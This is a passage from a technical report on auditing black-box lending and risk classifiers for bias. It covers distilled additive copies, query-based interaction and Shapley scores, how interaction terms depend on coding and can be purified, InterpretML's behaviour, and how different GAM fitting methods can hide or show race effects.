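Even an accurate copy of a black box can be misread. Suppose the bank's black box uses only the neighbourhood and has learned the coefficient of 3.01 from the previous section. A copy with both inputs would correctly give neighbourhood a coefficient of 3.01 and group a coefficient of 0, yet the two groups' approval rates differ by 44 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that a flat race curve can indicate whether a score is biased even if the score does not use race, but in this example it would be wrong to read the flat curve for group as a sign that the score is unbiased.

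The second model, fitted to the past decisions that the black box learned from, has coefficients of 2.20 for neighbourhood and 1.39 for group. From these, the auditor can see that the black box overweights neighbourhood by 0.81, and that the records contain a group effect for which neighbourhood could be a proxy.

Enouen and colleagues made a much closer copy of their blood-donation network. Single-variable curves reproduced about 90% of the variance in its predictions, and adding selected pairs of variables raised this to 98.5%. They also fitted an additive model directly to the donations. Gender and weight together mattered less in that model than in the network, which suggests that the network overestimated their combined effect.

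The advocates' main objection is that a copy can differ from the original where it matters most. The missing 1.5% might be spread thinly over everyone, but if it all fell on one person in a hundred, the copy would typically be wrong about those people by 1.2 standard deviations of the network's predictions. Errors that large could hide serious mistreatment of a small minority, so an auditor should measure the copy's error separately for each group.

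They also object that editing the copy doesn't repair the original, which the bank is still using. The bank could switch to the copy, but then it would be using a readable model instead of a black box. It could also correct the black box's output. Enouen and colleagues took the gender–weight effect that the copy had learned and removed it from the network's predictions. In that test, the invitation ratio between men and women rose from 92.4% to 98.6%, and the campaign's economic benefit stayed the same. This kind of correction can remove only effects that the copy has learned.

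### Interaction scores from queries

An auditor who can query the model may not need a full copy of it. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines interaction in a way that applies to any model. Two inputs interact if the model's output can't be written as the sum of two functions, one that ignores the first input and one that ignores the second. In a film review, for example, "not" and "good" interact because together they mean something that neither word contributes separately.

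To measure an interaction in a single decision, the auditor hides some of the inputs and records how the output changes. Let ν(T) be the output when the model sees only the inputs in the set T. For inputs i and j, the basic quantity is

Δ(T) = ν(T with i and j) − ν(T with i) − ν(T with j) + ν(T)

Δ is zero if the effects of the two inputs simply add up. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard ways to average Δ. The Banzhaf interaction score is the plain average of Δ over all sets T of the other inputs. The Shapley interaction score gives every size of T the same total weight.

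The loan classifier has only two inputs, so T is always empty and both scores equal a single Δ. Take an applicant from group 1 in neighbourhood 1, whose log-odds of approval are 1.79. The auditor has to fill in whatever input is hidden, and can do so in two ways:

| How the auditor fills in a hidden input | Both known | Only group known | Only neighbourhood known | Neither known | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
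| Average over all applicants | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over applicants who share the known value | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0 | −1.25 |

The classifier has no pair term, so the first method gives a score of zero. The second gives −1.25 because group and neighbourhood are so closely linked that knowing one provides most of the information the other would add. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so an auditor has to know which method a tool uses.

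The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. An input with n parts has 2^n sets of parts to try, or about a million when n is 20. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that can handle more than 1,000 parts if only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method still needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 parts.

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Their method hides random parts of a text and records the language model's output each time. It then trains boosted trees to predict the output from which parts were hidden, and computes the interactions from the trees. This works because, in language models, interactions among many parts tend to come with interactions among fewer of the same parts. In two tasks, when one part was removed from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting groups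 were also among the strongest. The trees are therefore another fitted copy of the model, but they cover only one input and its variations. The experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 parts.

Thies and colleagues also fit trees, but extract the scores much faster. Across 54 data sets, their method had lower errors than earlier ones, and it scales to more than 1,000 inputs. An optional second step corrects for the trees' mistakes. For groups larger than pairs, this step helps mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs, because its noise can grow quickly with the size of the group.

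For an audit, the main limitation is that each set of scores explains only one decision. Finding a general pattern of bias would require scores for many applicants, with thousands of queries for each. The language models that Butler and colleagues tested were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. It is also hard to check whether the results make sense to people. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that one test of SPEX compared its interactions with human annotations that listed words without marking which ones belonged together.

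Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked two popular query methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, against an explainable boosting machine, a model whose terms they could read. Both methods score single inputs rather than interactions. KernelSHAP's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.72 with the model's own ranking when it used 25 samples, and 0.87 with 500. LIME's correlation stayed near 0.63 however many samples it used, and only about six of its top ten inputs were in the model's own top ten.

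A dishonest developer could train a model to disguise its bias from explanation methods that hide inputs. Enouen and colleagues cite work in which researchers did this with black boxes. Hiding inputs creates unusual cases, and a model trained to detect them can give harmless answers to the auditor and biased ones to real applicants. Audits that use records of real decisions, such as group comparisons and Distill-and-Compare, avoid this problem if the records are genuine.

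### Shapley values and additive models

The Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, divides a prediction among single inputs. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, show how closely it is related to the readable models of the other camp. Any model's output can be split into terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups, much like an additive model. The Shapley value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ f_S / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i

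where f_S is the term for group S and |S| is the number of inputs in it. In other words, each input receives an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

For the loan applicant, the second method in the table above gives single-input terms of 1.46 for group and 1.58 for neighbourhood, and a pair term of −1.25. Adding half of the pair term to each single-input term gives Shapley values of 0.83 for group and 0.96 for neighbourhood. An auditor who sees only these two values cannot tell that they include an interaction.

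Enouen and Liu prove that single-input Shapley values are a reliable basis for testing hypotheses about a model only if the model's terms for pairs and larger groups of inputs are all zero. Scores for groups of up to k inputs are likewise unreliable when the model has interactions among more than k inputs. Before trusting Shapley values, an auditor can therefore train an additive model without interactions on the same data. If it matches the black box, the Shapley explanation is probably adequate.

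Enouen and Liu tried this on three data sets:

| Task and measure | Black box | Additive, single inputs only | Additive with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire, relative error | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the first two tasks, a Shapley explanation would obscure important interactions, but an additive model that includes them is slightly better than the black box. Neither approach works well on photographs, because the Shapley values leave out much of what the network does and the best additive model is 18 points less accurate than the network.

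The result narrows the disagreement, because a readable model would usually work as well wherever simple explanations of a black box are trustworthy. Where they aren't, an auditor needs interaction terms or something more complicated. Enouen and Liu train additive models by hiding inputs at random, so that the trained terms yield the Shapley values directly.

Equal accuracy is only a rough check, however, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. In the heart-attack study, the explainable boosting machine's predictions correlated at 0.986 or higher with those of the tree-based models, but at only 0.83 with those of two large pretrained networks of about the same accuracy. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the predictions, since only the pretrained networks were trained without extra weight on the rarer cases. Fitting the additive model to the black box's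 predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, is a stricter test.

### The accuracy argument

The last argument for keeping the black box is that it may predict better. Until recently, this argument was weak for tabular data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 data sets on which additive models were competitive with five black boxes, including XGBoost. None of the five was a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables, usually artificial, that makes predictions for a new table after reading its labelled rows as examples.

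These models have changed the comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings on 31 October 2026 for TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 data sets and 99 methods. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and the difference between two ratings determines how often one method should beat the other (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The last column below applies the usual Elo formula. "Room for improvement" is how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on the same data set.

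| Method | Type | Elo | Room for improvement | Expected wins against explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% | 97% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 71% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% | 70% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
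| Random forest, default settings | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 28.0% | 19% |

The explainable boosting machine usually loses to boosted trees by a small margin, but it loses to the best foundation models almost every time and by much more. Foundation models pulled ahead recently. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, was third on the first leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025). By October 2026 it was 25th, and almost all the methods above it were foundation models. A different readable model would probably not close the gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on numerical outcomes and found explainable boosting machines among the leaders.

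Lenders have reason to care about tabular foundation models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3, an older version of the model in the table, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. The gains may still be small. *TabTune* (2025) puts foundation models' typical accuracy advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points, though its figures predate the current leaders.

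The advocates can answer that the accuracy gap nearly disappears on some data. In the heart-attack study, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.843, against 0.844 for both CatBoost and TabICL, a foundation model from 2025. All ten models were within 0.005 of each other once the researchers removed two features that people usually acquire only after a diagnosis. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. A bank can run the same comparison on its own records to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

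They can also question the benchmarks, since models score higher on a leaderboard for learning dangerous patterns like the asthma term. Some of the new accuracy may also carry over to readable models. For example, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses a foundation model to choose the feature pairs for an additive model.

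## Whether an interaction term has one meaning

An analyst can write the same log-linear model with many different sets of terms. The probabilities are identical in every version, but the terms can differ in size and even in sign. This is a problem for anyone who audits a model by reading its terms, because they assume that a number such as 0.69 for group and loan means something by itself.

### Coding the variables

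In the loan example, each matching pair of variables multiplies the weight of a combination by a fixed factor, which is 2 for group and loan. To write this as a formula, an analyst has to represent the two values of each variable by numbers, usually −1 and +1 or 0 and 1.

If A and Y are coded as −1 and +1, the expression (1 + AY)/2 equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If they are coded as 0 and 1, the expression 1 − A − Y + 2AY gives the same results. Multiplying either expression by ln 2 gives the A–Y factor's contribution to the logarithm of the weight. Unlike the first expression, the second contains A and Y on their own, so it changes their main effects.

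| Term | Coded −1/+1 | Coded 0/1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (group) | 0 | −2.08 |
| X (neighbourhood) | 0 | −2.48 |
| Y (loan) | 0 | −1.79 |
| A–X | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| X–Y | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| A–Y | 0.35 | 1.39 |

The main effect of group is zero in one column and −ln 8 = −2.08 in the other. The second value comes from 0/1 coding, in which a main effect describes only the people for whom every other variable is 0 (the reference level). Here they are the refused applicants in neighbourhood 0, among whom group 1 is outnumbered 24 to 3. The two groups are equally large overall, so −2.08 does not mean that group 1 is rare, though an auditor might read it that way.

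The pair terms differ only in scale. Both versions of the A–Y term correspond to an odds ratio of 4: the auditor exponentiates 1.39 directly, and multiplies 0.35 by four first. If the variables have more than two values, each pair term is a table, and single entries can change sign from one version to another. The following combination of four entries never changes:

θ(a, b) − θ(a, b′) − θ(a′, b) + θ(a′, b′)

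It is the logarithm of the odds ratio for those four cells. An auditor who uses odds ratios instead of single entries therefore gets the same result under any coding, as long as no larger interaction term contains the same pair of variables.

### When a larger term contains the pair

Suppose a second bank favours different groups in its two neighbourhoods. In neighbourhood 1 it approves 2/3 of applicants from group 1 and 1/3 of those from group 0. In neighbourhood 0 the rates are swapped. The odds ratio between group and loan is 4 in one neighbourhood and 1/4 in the other, so the model needs a three-variable term, A–X–Y. It also has an A–Y term, whose value depends on how the analyst defines it:

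| Definition | A–Y term | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Coded 0/1, neighbourhood 0 as reference | −1.39 | The log odds ratio in neighbourhood 0 |
| Coded 0/1, neighbourhood 1 as reference | +1.39 | The log odds ratio in neighbourhood 1 |
| Coded −1/+1 | 0 | The average of the two neighbourhoods, counted equally |
| Average over applicants, 80% of them in neighbourhood 1 | +0.83 | The average, weighted by where people live |

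The last row assumes that where people live is independent of their group. All four numbers are correct, but an auditor who looked only at this term could report favouritism towards group 0, towards group 1, or towards neither. The weighted average can also change while the bank's rules stay the same. If 80% of applicants lived in neighbourhood 0 instead, it would be −0.83.

A pair term therefore cannot be interpreted alone when a higher-order term contains the same two variables. *SAILS* (2026) applies the corresponding criterion to a model's inputs, counting two variables as interacting if any term that contains both is non-zero. By the same criterion, group and loan are linked at the second bank even when the A–Y term is zero, because the A–X–Y term is non-zero.

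The problem carries over to classifiers, one order lower. With neighbourhood 0 as the reference, the second bank's rule is

log-odds of approval = 0.69 − 1.39·A − 1.39·X + 2.77·A·X

The coefficient of group is negative, although four out of five applicants live where the bank favours group 1. To find out how the bank treats these applicants, the auditor has to add the coefficient of A·X to the coefficient of group. The sum is +1.39 in every version of the formula.

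### AND, OR and XOR

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue against interpreting interaction terms before fixing their form and stating a data distribution. This warning comes from people who want to read the terms, including Caruana, whose asthma example is central to the advocates' case.

They begin with two yes/no inputs. Take a model whose output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It has at least three simple versions:

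| Version | If the first input is 1 | If the second input is 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 if both are 1 |
| OR | +1 | +1 | −1 if at least one is 1 |
| XOR | +½ | +½ | −½ if exactly one is 1 |

In the first version neither input has an effect by itself, and in the second each adds a full point. The two versions give the same output in all four cases, even though their interactions look like different kinds of logic. AND and OR are both XOR with main effects added. In the form that Lengerich and colleagues recommend, the AND and OR interactions have the same strength and opposite signs.

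A similar problem arises with continuous variables. The function X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ has two main effects and an interaction term as written, but it equals (X₁ + 1)(X₂ + 1) − 1, which has only an interaction term. If X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, the interaction term accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second.

An analyst can convert one version to the other just by measuring the inputs from a different zero point. For example, in a loan model with a product of group and income, the coefficient of group applies to people who earn nothing if income is measured from zero, and to people who earn the median if income is measured from the median.

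This has misled researchers. An earlier study tested random forests on simulated genetic data and seemed to show that they learn interactions poorly. Its "interaction only" simulation had main effects of zero, and its "synergistic" simulation had both main effects and an interaction. When Lengerich and colleagues rewrote both in their recommended form, the interaction was 0.25 in each, but the main effects were 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. They conclude that the random forests did learn interactions, but were biased toward those between variables with strong main effects.

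Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. A product of two positive variables is an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum with no interaction. Loan classifiers work with log-odds, whereas people usually think about approval rates, and an empty pair table doesn't guarantee that the gap in approval rates is the same everywhere. Suppose the bank in the original example multiplied everyone's odds of approval by 6. Group 1's advantage would still be an odds ratio of 4 in both neighbourhoods, with no interaction. But the gap in approval rates would be 7 points in neighbourhood 1 (97% against 90%) and 30 points in neighbourhood 0 (80% against 50%).

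### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as the part of the output's variation that no smaller set of the variables can express. They recommend the functional ANOVA, a decomposition in which every row and column of a pair table averages zero when each cell is weighted by the share of people in it.

They call the conversion to this form purification. It leaves all predictions unchanged, and works as follows for the second bank's classifier, with half of the applicants in each group and 80% in neighbourhood 1:

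1. Take each row of the pair table, compute its weighted average, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's variable. The row for group 1 has the entries 2.77 and 0, with an average of 2.22, so the effect of being in group 1 changes from −1.39 to +0.83.
2. Do the same for each column. The effect of neighbourhood becomes the same for both neighbourhoods.
3. Repeat the first two steps until every row and column averages zero. Here one round is enough, because group and neighbourhood are independent.
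4. Shift each main effect so that it averages zero, and add the difference to the intercept.

| Group | Neighbourhood | Pair table at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.22 | −1.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

The purified group effect is +0.42 for group 1 and −0.42 for group 0, a difference of 0.83, as in the last row of the earlier table. The pair table contains the departures from this average difference, which are large enough in neighbourhood 0 to reverse its sign.

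For larger terms, the procedure starts at the highest order and works downwards. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes how purifying a term with d variables moves its averages into d terms with one fewer variable, which then need purifying too. In a joint model, purifying A–X–Y therefore changes A–X, X–Y and A–Y. Lengerich and colleagues found in simulations that the first round completes almost all of the purification, though very strong correlations between variables slow the process.

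Purification doesn't create interactions where a model has none. The original loan classifier has no pair term, so its pair table stays empty whatever the weights.

The weights are hard to choose because, according to Lengerich and colleagues, the correct ones come from the true distribution of the population, which is seldom known. They tried three substitutes: equal weights for all cells, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. These substitutes can differ more in more detailed tables, where more cells contain few or no people.

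### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues tested two kinds of additive model. The first was XGBoost with very small trees. A tree with one split uses one variable, and a tree with two levels of splits can use a pair, so the trees add up to curves for single variables and tables for pairs. The second was the method of Lou and colleagues, as implemented in InterpretML, which fits the curves first and then adds the pair tables.

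Some models were trained on the COMPAS data to imitate the commercial score, and others to predict actual reoffending. Many main effects that XGBoost learned directly had the opposite sign to those in the other models, so an auditor could have concluded from one model that a characteristic raised the risk score and from another that it lowered it. After purification, the main effects of XGBoost with pairwise interactions were much closer to those in the other models.

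The reversed signs in the COMPAS result may not come from main effects hidden in pair tables. The paper uses the name XGB for the version without pair tables, which has nothing to purify. If the reversed signs belong to that version, they come from the way it was trained. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the choice of weighting distribution can change the sign of an effect. It first reports that this occasionally happens, and later that the choice changes the strength but not the sign. In both passages, the strength of the effects depends a good deal on the distribution.

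In the housing example, XGBoost was trained to predict California house prices from census data, and it learned a pair table for latitude and longitude. Before purification, the highest values in this table were in the Pacific Ocean. The latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco meet there, so a table that still contains the separate effects of latitude and longitude can easily peak at that point. Purification moved these effects out of the table, and the peak disappeared.

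The third data set, MIMIC-III, contains intensive care records, and the models predicted which patients would die in hospital. In the InterpretML model, purification hardly changed the curve for age, but it significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because this variable is in many interactions. Around a value of 50, the shape of that curve also depended on the weights. Fitting the curves first had kept some, but not all, of the main effects out of the pair tables.

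Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since the predictions had not changed, the pair tables must already have contained this noise. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of a smooth relationship if the variable also appears in pair tables.

### The zero-sum rule

Advocates can reply that a suitable constraint removes the ambiguity. Enouen and Sugiyama require each term's entries to sum to zero over the values of any one variable, with the others held fixed. In a pair table, for example, every row and column sums to zero. At each training step, they remove the part of the change that smaller terms could express. Every distribution the model can represent then has exactly one set of terms, so two analysts with the same fitted distribution will read the same numbers.

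Their appendix compares this rule with the textbook one, which sets every entry at a reference level to zero. They prefer their own rule for numerical reasons. With reference levels, the terms depend heavily on the probability of a single base combination, which may be extremely rare in a table with many columns. Some choices of base can be arbitrarily worse than others, and searching for a good one isn't worth the work. Balanced terms also suit a training procedure that starts with every term at zero. These are good reasons to use the rule in training, but they don't help an auditor decide which form to read.

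Uniqueness doesn't settle that question either, because the textbook rule also gives unique terms, as does each of the four definitions of the second bank's A–Y term. For two-valued variables, the zero-sum rule gives the same terms as −1/+1 coding, in which the second bank's A–Y term is zero. An auditor who searched that model's pair terms for a link between group and loan would find none, although group changes the odds of approval fourfold in both neighbourhoods.

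The zero-sum rule amounts to purification with equal weights for all values. In the income data, the race column has five values, and each counts for one fifth of the average, even though most people in the data are White. An auditor who wants to know about the population as a whole would need different weights.

In models that are not fully hierarchical, the choice of rule affects which probabilities the model can learn as well as how its terms are written. MAHGenTa, for example, can add a three-variable term when only one of the three pairs inside it is in the model. If it includes A–X–Y but not A–Y, the zero-sum rule forces the log odds ratios between group and loan in the two neighbourhoods to sum to zero. With the same list of terms, the textbook rule would instead force the log odds ratio in the reference neighbourhood to be zero.

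### Choosing a form that fits the question

Biologists have the same problem with models of proteins and DNA, and have worked on it more systematically. A common model is the Potts model, a log-linear model with main effects and pair terms in which each variable is the building block at one position of the sequence. Biologists call a choice of form a gauge, a term from physics. *GaugeFixer* presents software for converting between forms and gives a minimal example in which a one-letter sequence scores 0 for A and 2 for B. Setting the constant, the term for A and the term for B to 0, 0 and 2 gives the same scores as setting them to 1, −1 and 1.

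Variables with more values leave more room for choice. According to *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019), a pair table for variables with q values has (q − 1)² free entries. With 20 amino acids, that is 361 out of 400, and convention determines the other 39. The conventions the paper lists include the zero-sum rule and measuring everything relative to the most frequent amino acid at each position, the least frequent one, or the one in a reference protein known as the wild type.

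The wild-type form suits questions about mutations because each term describes a departure from a protein that exists. In favor of the zero-sum form, *Inferring interaction partners from protein sequences* (2016) points out that it attributes as little as possible to the pair terms, so what remains in them cannot come from single positions. There is also evidence that this works, since the overall size of a pair table in this form is a good predictor of whether two positions touch in the folded protein. Biologists can check these predictions against known structures, but an auditor has no comparable record of which terms are biased.

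Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, derive a family of forms for models with interactions of every order. They write that strategies for choosing among these forms have received little attention, even though nobody can interpret the parameters without choosing one. GaugeFixer illustrates the choice with a short genetic sequence that has several distinct high-scoring variants. It pairs each peak with its own probability distribution over sequences, so an analyst can examine the same model from several points of view.

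An auditor could do the same. To explain the second bank's overall gap, the auditor should take the weights from that bank's applicants. For a complaint from someone in neighbourhood 0, the reference should be that neighbourhood, because an average dominated by the other neighbourhood has the wrong sign. In machine learning, too, *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states that its terms depend on the chosen distribution, and it uses the distribution of the training data.

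Two models must be in the same form before they can be compared. *PHASE* (2026), which models the shapes that proteins take, converts separately fitted Potts models to the zero-sum form before comparing them. Weights based on each year's applicants could mislead an auditor comparing a bank's models from two years. If applicants moved from neighbourhood 1 to neighbourhood 0 between those years, the second bank's A–Y term could go from +0.83 to −0.83 even if the bank's policy stayed the same. Using the same weights for both years avoids this.

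The form also affects what happens when someone edits the model. If an analyst deletes the group coefficient, −1.39, from the second bank's formula, the gap in neighbourhood 0 disappears, but the gap in neighbourhood 1 grows from 33 points to 56. If neighbourhood 1 were the reference, deleting the group coefficient would remove the gap there and widen the one in neighbourhood 0. In the zero-sum form, the coefficient is already zero, so deleting it would change nothing.

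This problem also arises in protein research. *Selection originating from protein stability/foldability* (2016) keeps pair terms only for positions that are close together in the folded protein, since the others are mostly noise. Changing the form is harmless after the other terms are dropped, but the paper advises against doing it before then, because that may significantly change the total of the remaining terms.

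### What the current software does

Published descriptions of explainable boosting machines conflict on whether training purifies the terms. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) states that it does, and that each curve therefore contains the whole main effect of its variable. The software's documentation suggests otherwise.

InterpretML's *EBM Internals* lists every number in a small model trained on four cases. In the pair table, the four cells that contain a case have the values −0.84, −0.67, 0.98 and 0.53. They sum to zero, so the software has centred the table as a whole. But each case has a row to itself, so no row averages zero. Purification with these weights would set all four cells to zero and move the entire pattern into the curve for the first variable, so the apparent interaction is a main effect.

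In InterpretML, purification is a separate step that the user has to request. The *purify* function takes a table and a set of weights, and returns the purified table, the main effects it removed, and an intercept. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* records that the developers moved the function from a research folder to the public tools in June 2024. The training options listed in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* do not include purification, and the March 2026 release notes, reproduced in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), mention no change to it.

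An auditor with access to the fitted model can do the conversion, because the model stores the weight of the training data in every cell. The auditor then has to add the removed main effects to the existing curves, which takes some care because the pair tables normally use coarser divisions than the curves (up to 64 intervals per variable, against 1,024).

Centring also changes the intercept. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* explains that the intercept starts as the log-odds of the outcome in the training data and ends as the model's average output on the log-odds scale. An auditor who converts the final intercept into a probability will therefore not generally get the share of positive cases in the data.

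People who interpret these models have noticed that the curves and tables overlap. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* found an unexpected pattern in a pair table of its storm-cloud model and attributed it to a correction of the main effects, since the software trains pair tables on the errors that the curves leave. If that is right, the pattern is little evidence of how the two variables act together, and the curves alone are misleading too.

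The documentation also warns that InterpretML's function for forcing a curve to rise or fall steadily does not change the pair tables. If a prediction must never fall as income rises, the user should exclude every pair that contains income. Otherwise, the prediction may still fall as income rises, even though the edited curve does not.

Some analysts may prefer to leave out the pairs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* found that pair tables could lead to misleading conclusions about loans from Lending Club. In its tests with zero to nine pairs, including all nine raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by only 0.4%. Without pair tables, the choice of weights can only move a whole curve up or down, so the differences along the curve have one meaning on the log-odds scale.

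However, this solution changes the model. A classifier without a pair table, trained on the second bank's records, would approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 in both neighbourhoods. Its group coefficient would be easy to read and would describe the new classifier correctly, but an auditor could not learn from it that the bank had favoured group 0 in neighbourhood 0.

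## Whether inspection finds the bias

Even after putting a model's terms into a suitable form, an auditor can miss a bias in the data, either because the fitted model doesn't show it or because the auditor doesn't notice it. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with additive classifiers, and the results are less encouraging than the asthma story.

### Similar accuracy, different curves for race

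In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared nine ways of fitting a generalized additive model (GAM), in this case a classifier with one curve per variable and no pair tables. One of their ten data sets was COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. On these records, six of the methods reached an AUC between 0.742 and 0.745, so accuracy gave little reason to choose among them.

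The models disagreed about race, however. The standard explainable boosting machine showed a clear effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, as did two statistical methods, splines and the fused lasso. A variant of the explainable boosting machine showed almost none. Its AUC was 0.745, against 0.743 for the standard version, so a court that chose the model with the higher AUC would have seen hardly any sign of racial bias.

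The standard version updates each variable's curve in turn. The variant, which Chang and colleagues call best-first, always updates the curve that will reduce the error most, so it concentrates on a few strong variables.

The next table compares them by their average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A lower loss is better. The last three columns show the change from the standard version.

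| COMPAS | People | Loss, standard version | Best-first | Standard without race | Standard without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.5% | +0.1% | +0.2% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.7% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.5% | +6.1% | −1.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.3% | +1.4% | −5.3% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.8% | −0.3% | +1.0% |

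Across all defendants, the best-first version has a loss of 0.589, half a percent worse than the standard version. For Asian defendants its loss is 6.5% worse, and leaving race out of the standard version raises their loss almost as much. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, so a rise of 0.030 per person totals 0.93. A model can lose that much on one person by giving the actual outcome a probability of 20% instead of 50%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the best-first version had a lower loss than the standard version.

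The Adult data, the same income records that Enouen and Sugiyama used, contain larger minorities.

| Adult | People | Loss, standard version | Best-first | Standard without race | Standard without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | +5.3% | +0.2% | +2.3% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | +5.2% | 0.0% | +2.3% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | +5.4% | +1.0% | +4.8% |
| Native American | 311 | 0.204 | +7.1% | +5.6% | −1.6% |
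| Other | 271 | 0.137 | +19.1% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | +4.8% | +0.1% | +1.5% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | +7.4% | +0.3% | +5.8% |

Here the best-first version is worse than the standard version for every group, so the two models are not really equally good, although their AUCs are close (0.928 and 0.930). The trials that leave out a column are more informative. When the race column is left out, the loss stays the same for White people but rises by 5.6% for Native Americans. When the sex column is left out, the loss rises almost four times as much for women as for men.

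A higher loss means that the model predicts less well for a group, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the group unfavourably. The tables do show that overall accuracy can hide a sensitive attribute's contribution, because the attribute may matter for only a few people.

### Where the missing effect goes

Chang and colleagues think the best-first version attributes race's effect to stronger variables that correlate with race. In the loan example, neighbourhood is the better single predictor of approval, so a best-first method starts with it and turns to group only when group would reduce the remaining error by more. By then, neighbourhood's coefficient already captures part of the signal the two variables share. If training stops early, group ends up with less than its full coefficient of 1.39. A method that penalizes each variable may leave group out, and then neighbourhood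 gets the coefficient of 3.01.

On most measures, the bank would hardly notice if group were removed from the classifier. Every applicant's yes-or-no prediction stays the same, so accuracy stays at 81.8%. The average loss rises from 0.450 to 0.474. Most of that increase comes from the 10 in 66 applicants who live where the other group is in the majority. Their loss rises by 19%, compared with 1% for everyone else.

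A method that spreads weight over all the variables can make the opposite error. Suppose a bank bases approval only on neighbourhood. Group still predicts approval because of where people live, so group gains some weight early in training and loses it only after many more rounds. If training stops too soon, the auditor sees a group effect that is not in the bank's rule. Chang and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes. They recommend the one that spreads its weight because it alerts people to possible biases, which they can then investigate.

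A flat curve for race may also be correct. Leaving race out of the COMPAS model raised the overall loss by only 0.1%. That would happen if the other variables carried the same information as race, or if race made little difference to the outcome. The curve looks the same in both cases, so the auditor has to check how well the other variables predict race to tell them apart.

A preference for few variables does not fully explain the disagreement either. Chang and colleagues measure this preference by adding a model's curves back one at a time, the most useful first, and recording how quickly the error falls. On COMPAS, the fused lasso scored 17.2 and the best-first version 17.0, on a scale where a model that uses all its variables evenly would score about 50. The fused lasso showed the race effect despite its low score.

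Chang and colleagues also replaced the real outcomes in six data sets with outcomes generated from known curves. They scored how closely each method recovered those curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best, and kept each method's lowest score over five ways of generating the outcomes. These lowest scores averaged 53.8 for the fused lasso, 38.1 for the standard explainable boosting machine and 22.8 for the best-first version. The standard machine, which Chang and colleagues prefer for finding bias, therefore recovered the curves better than the best-first version but less well than the fused lasso.

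### Log-linear models with few terms

Log-linear models carry the same risk because they also include only some of the possible terms. For example, the two stroke models described earlier differed on gender.

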